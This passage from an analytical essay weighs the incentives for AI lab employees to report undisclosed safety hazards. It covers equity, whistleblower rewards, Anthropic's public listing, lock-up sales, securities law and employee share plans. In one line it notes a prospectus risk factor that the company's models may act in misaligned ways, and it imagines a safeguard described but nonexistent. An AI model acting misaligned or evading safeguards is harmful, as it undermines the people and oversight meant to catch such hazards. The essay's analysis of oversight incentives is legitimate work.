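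Compensation seems the most useful of the four because it works even when a hazard breaks no law and there is no fine to share, as long as the law protects the report. But it would have to cover nearly all of the lost equity. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the employee in the example breaks even with the reward only if compensation covers 95% of that equity.

### What changes when a lab goes public

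Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 weakened one kind of leverage the company has over employees, because those who can sell vested shares on the stock market no longer depend on it to arrange a sale. The change is gradual, as eligible staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. Later stages run well into 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

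An employee with $2 million in vested shares who sold 45% of them would have $1.1 million left at risk. This would lower the sanction needed in the break-even example from $20 million to $11 million. Selling also reduces the loss if a tip lowers the share price. It doesn't protect unvested shares, which the company still controls.

An employee has to sell shares before learning of a serious undisclosed hazard, because selling afterwards and then reporting it could lead to prosecution for insider trading. After the early sales, most Anthropic staff must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait 60 days between setting up a plan and selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An employee generally cannot start such a plan while holding important inside information, but an existing plan can usually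 continue. People who sell regularly will therefore be freer to report than those who keep all their shares.

A public share price also makes lost equity easier to value in court, although the value can change quickly. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day and fell by as much as 10% in early trading the next morning, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 in a 10% fall. It would be hard to tell how much of a later fall a tip had caused.

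When a lab goes public, securities law covers more of what it says about safety. Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors, the first being that its models may act in misaligned ways. An employee who knew that the prospectus described a nonexistent safeguard could report a possible securities violation.

The sanction might then be large enough to matter. Sayidali and colleagues mention an $18 million SEC penalty in 2024 for an agreement that impeded whistleblowing. A 30% share of that penalty would be $5.4 million. With a 20% chance of success, the expected reward would be $1.08 million, close to the $1.2 million expected loss in the example.

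Staff of listed companies can also use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which is meant to restore a whistleblower to the position they would have been in without retaliation. Gitau and colleagues consider this remedy broader than double back pay, though the act does not mention equity either. The Supreme Court has extended the act's protection to employees of a listed company's contractors, which might help some outside evaluators.

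### Owners who want to prevent a disaster

Equity can also give employees a reason to speak up, because a disaster could destroy the value of their shares. Wu, Cao and Zhang (2023), in *Do non-executive employees matter in curbing corporate financial fraud?*, studied Chinese companies that introduced employee share plans at different times. Fraud fell significantly after the plans began. The effect came from shares held by ordinary employees rather than executives, and it was stronger at companies with weak governance.

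This is better causal evidence than comparing firms that grant many options with firms that grant few. But it concerns financial fraud, which usually hurts shareholders once it is discovered. A dangerous AI model could do much of its harm to people who own no shares in the lab. A shareholder can lose at most the value of their shares, however many other people the model harms.

Employees with equity have a financial interest in preventing a disaster, but that interest often favours an internal report over an outside tip. Suppose an employee with $2 million in shares believes that a hazard could halve their value. After an internal report, the company would fix the hazard quietly, which would delay a release and lower the share price by 5%. A tip would lead to a public investigation and lower it by 15%. If we ignore retaliation and assume that either report gets the hazard fixed, an internal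 report benefits the employee when the chance of disaster is above 10%, and a tip does so only when it is above 30%. The internal report is always the better choice because it lowers the share price less.

If managers act on only half of internal reports, a tip becomes the better choice once the chance of disaster exceeds 50%. Equity therefore encourages internal reporting most when the hazard is an honest mistake and managers are likely to fix it. It encourages silence when the hazard is unlikely to hurt the share price, or when the employee expects to sell before it does.

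Even an employee who owns shares and worries about a disaster may leave the report to someone else. In this example, preventing a disaster that has a 20% chance of happening is worth $200,000 to the employee, before the cost of the fix. All the other shareholders benefit too, but only the employee who reports risks retaliation, which had an expected cost of $1.2 million in the break-even example. An internal report about a colleague's mistake might carry little of that risk, while one that challenges a decision by the founders could carry much more. At Anthropic, the seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so employees cannot outvote them.
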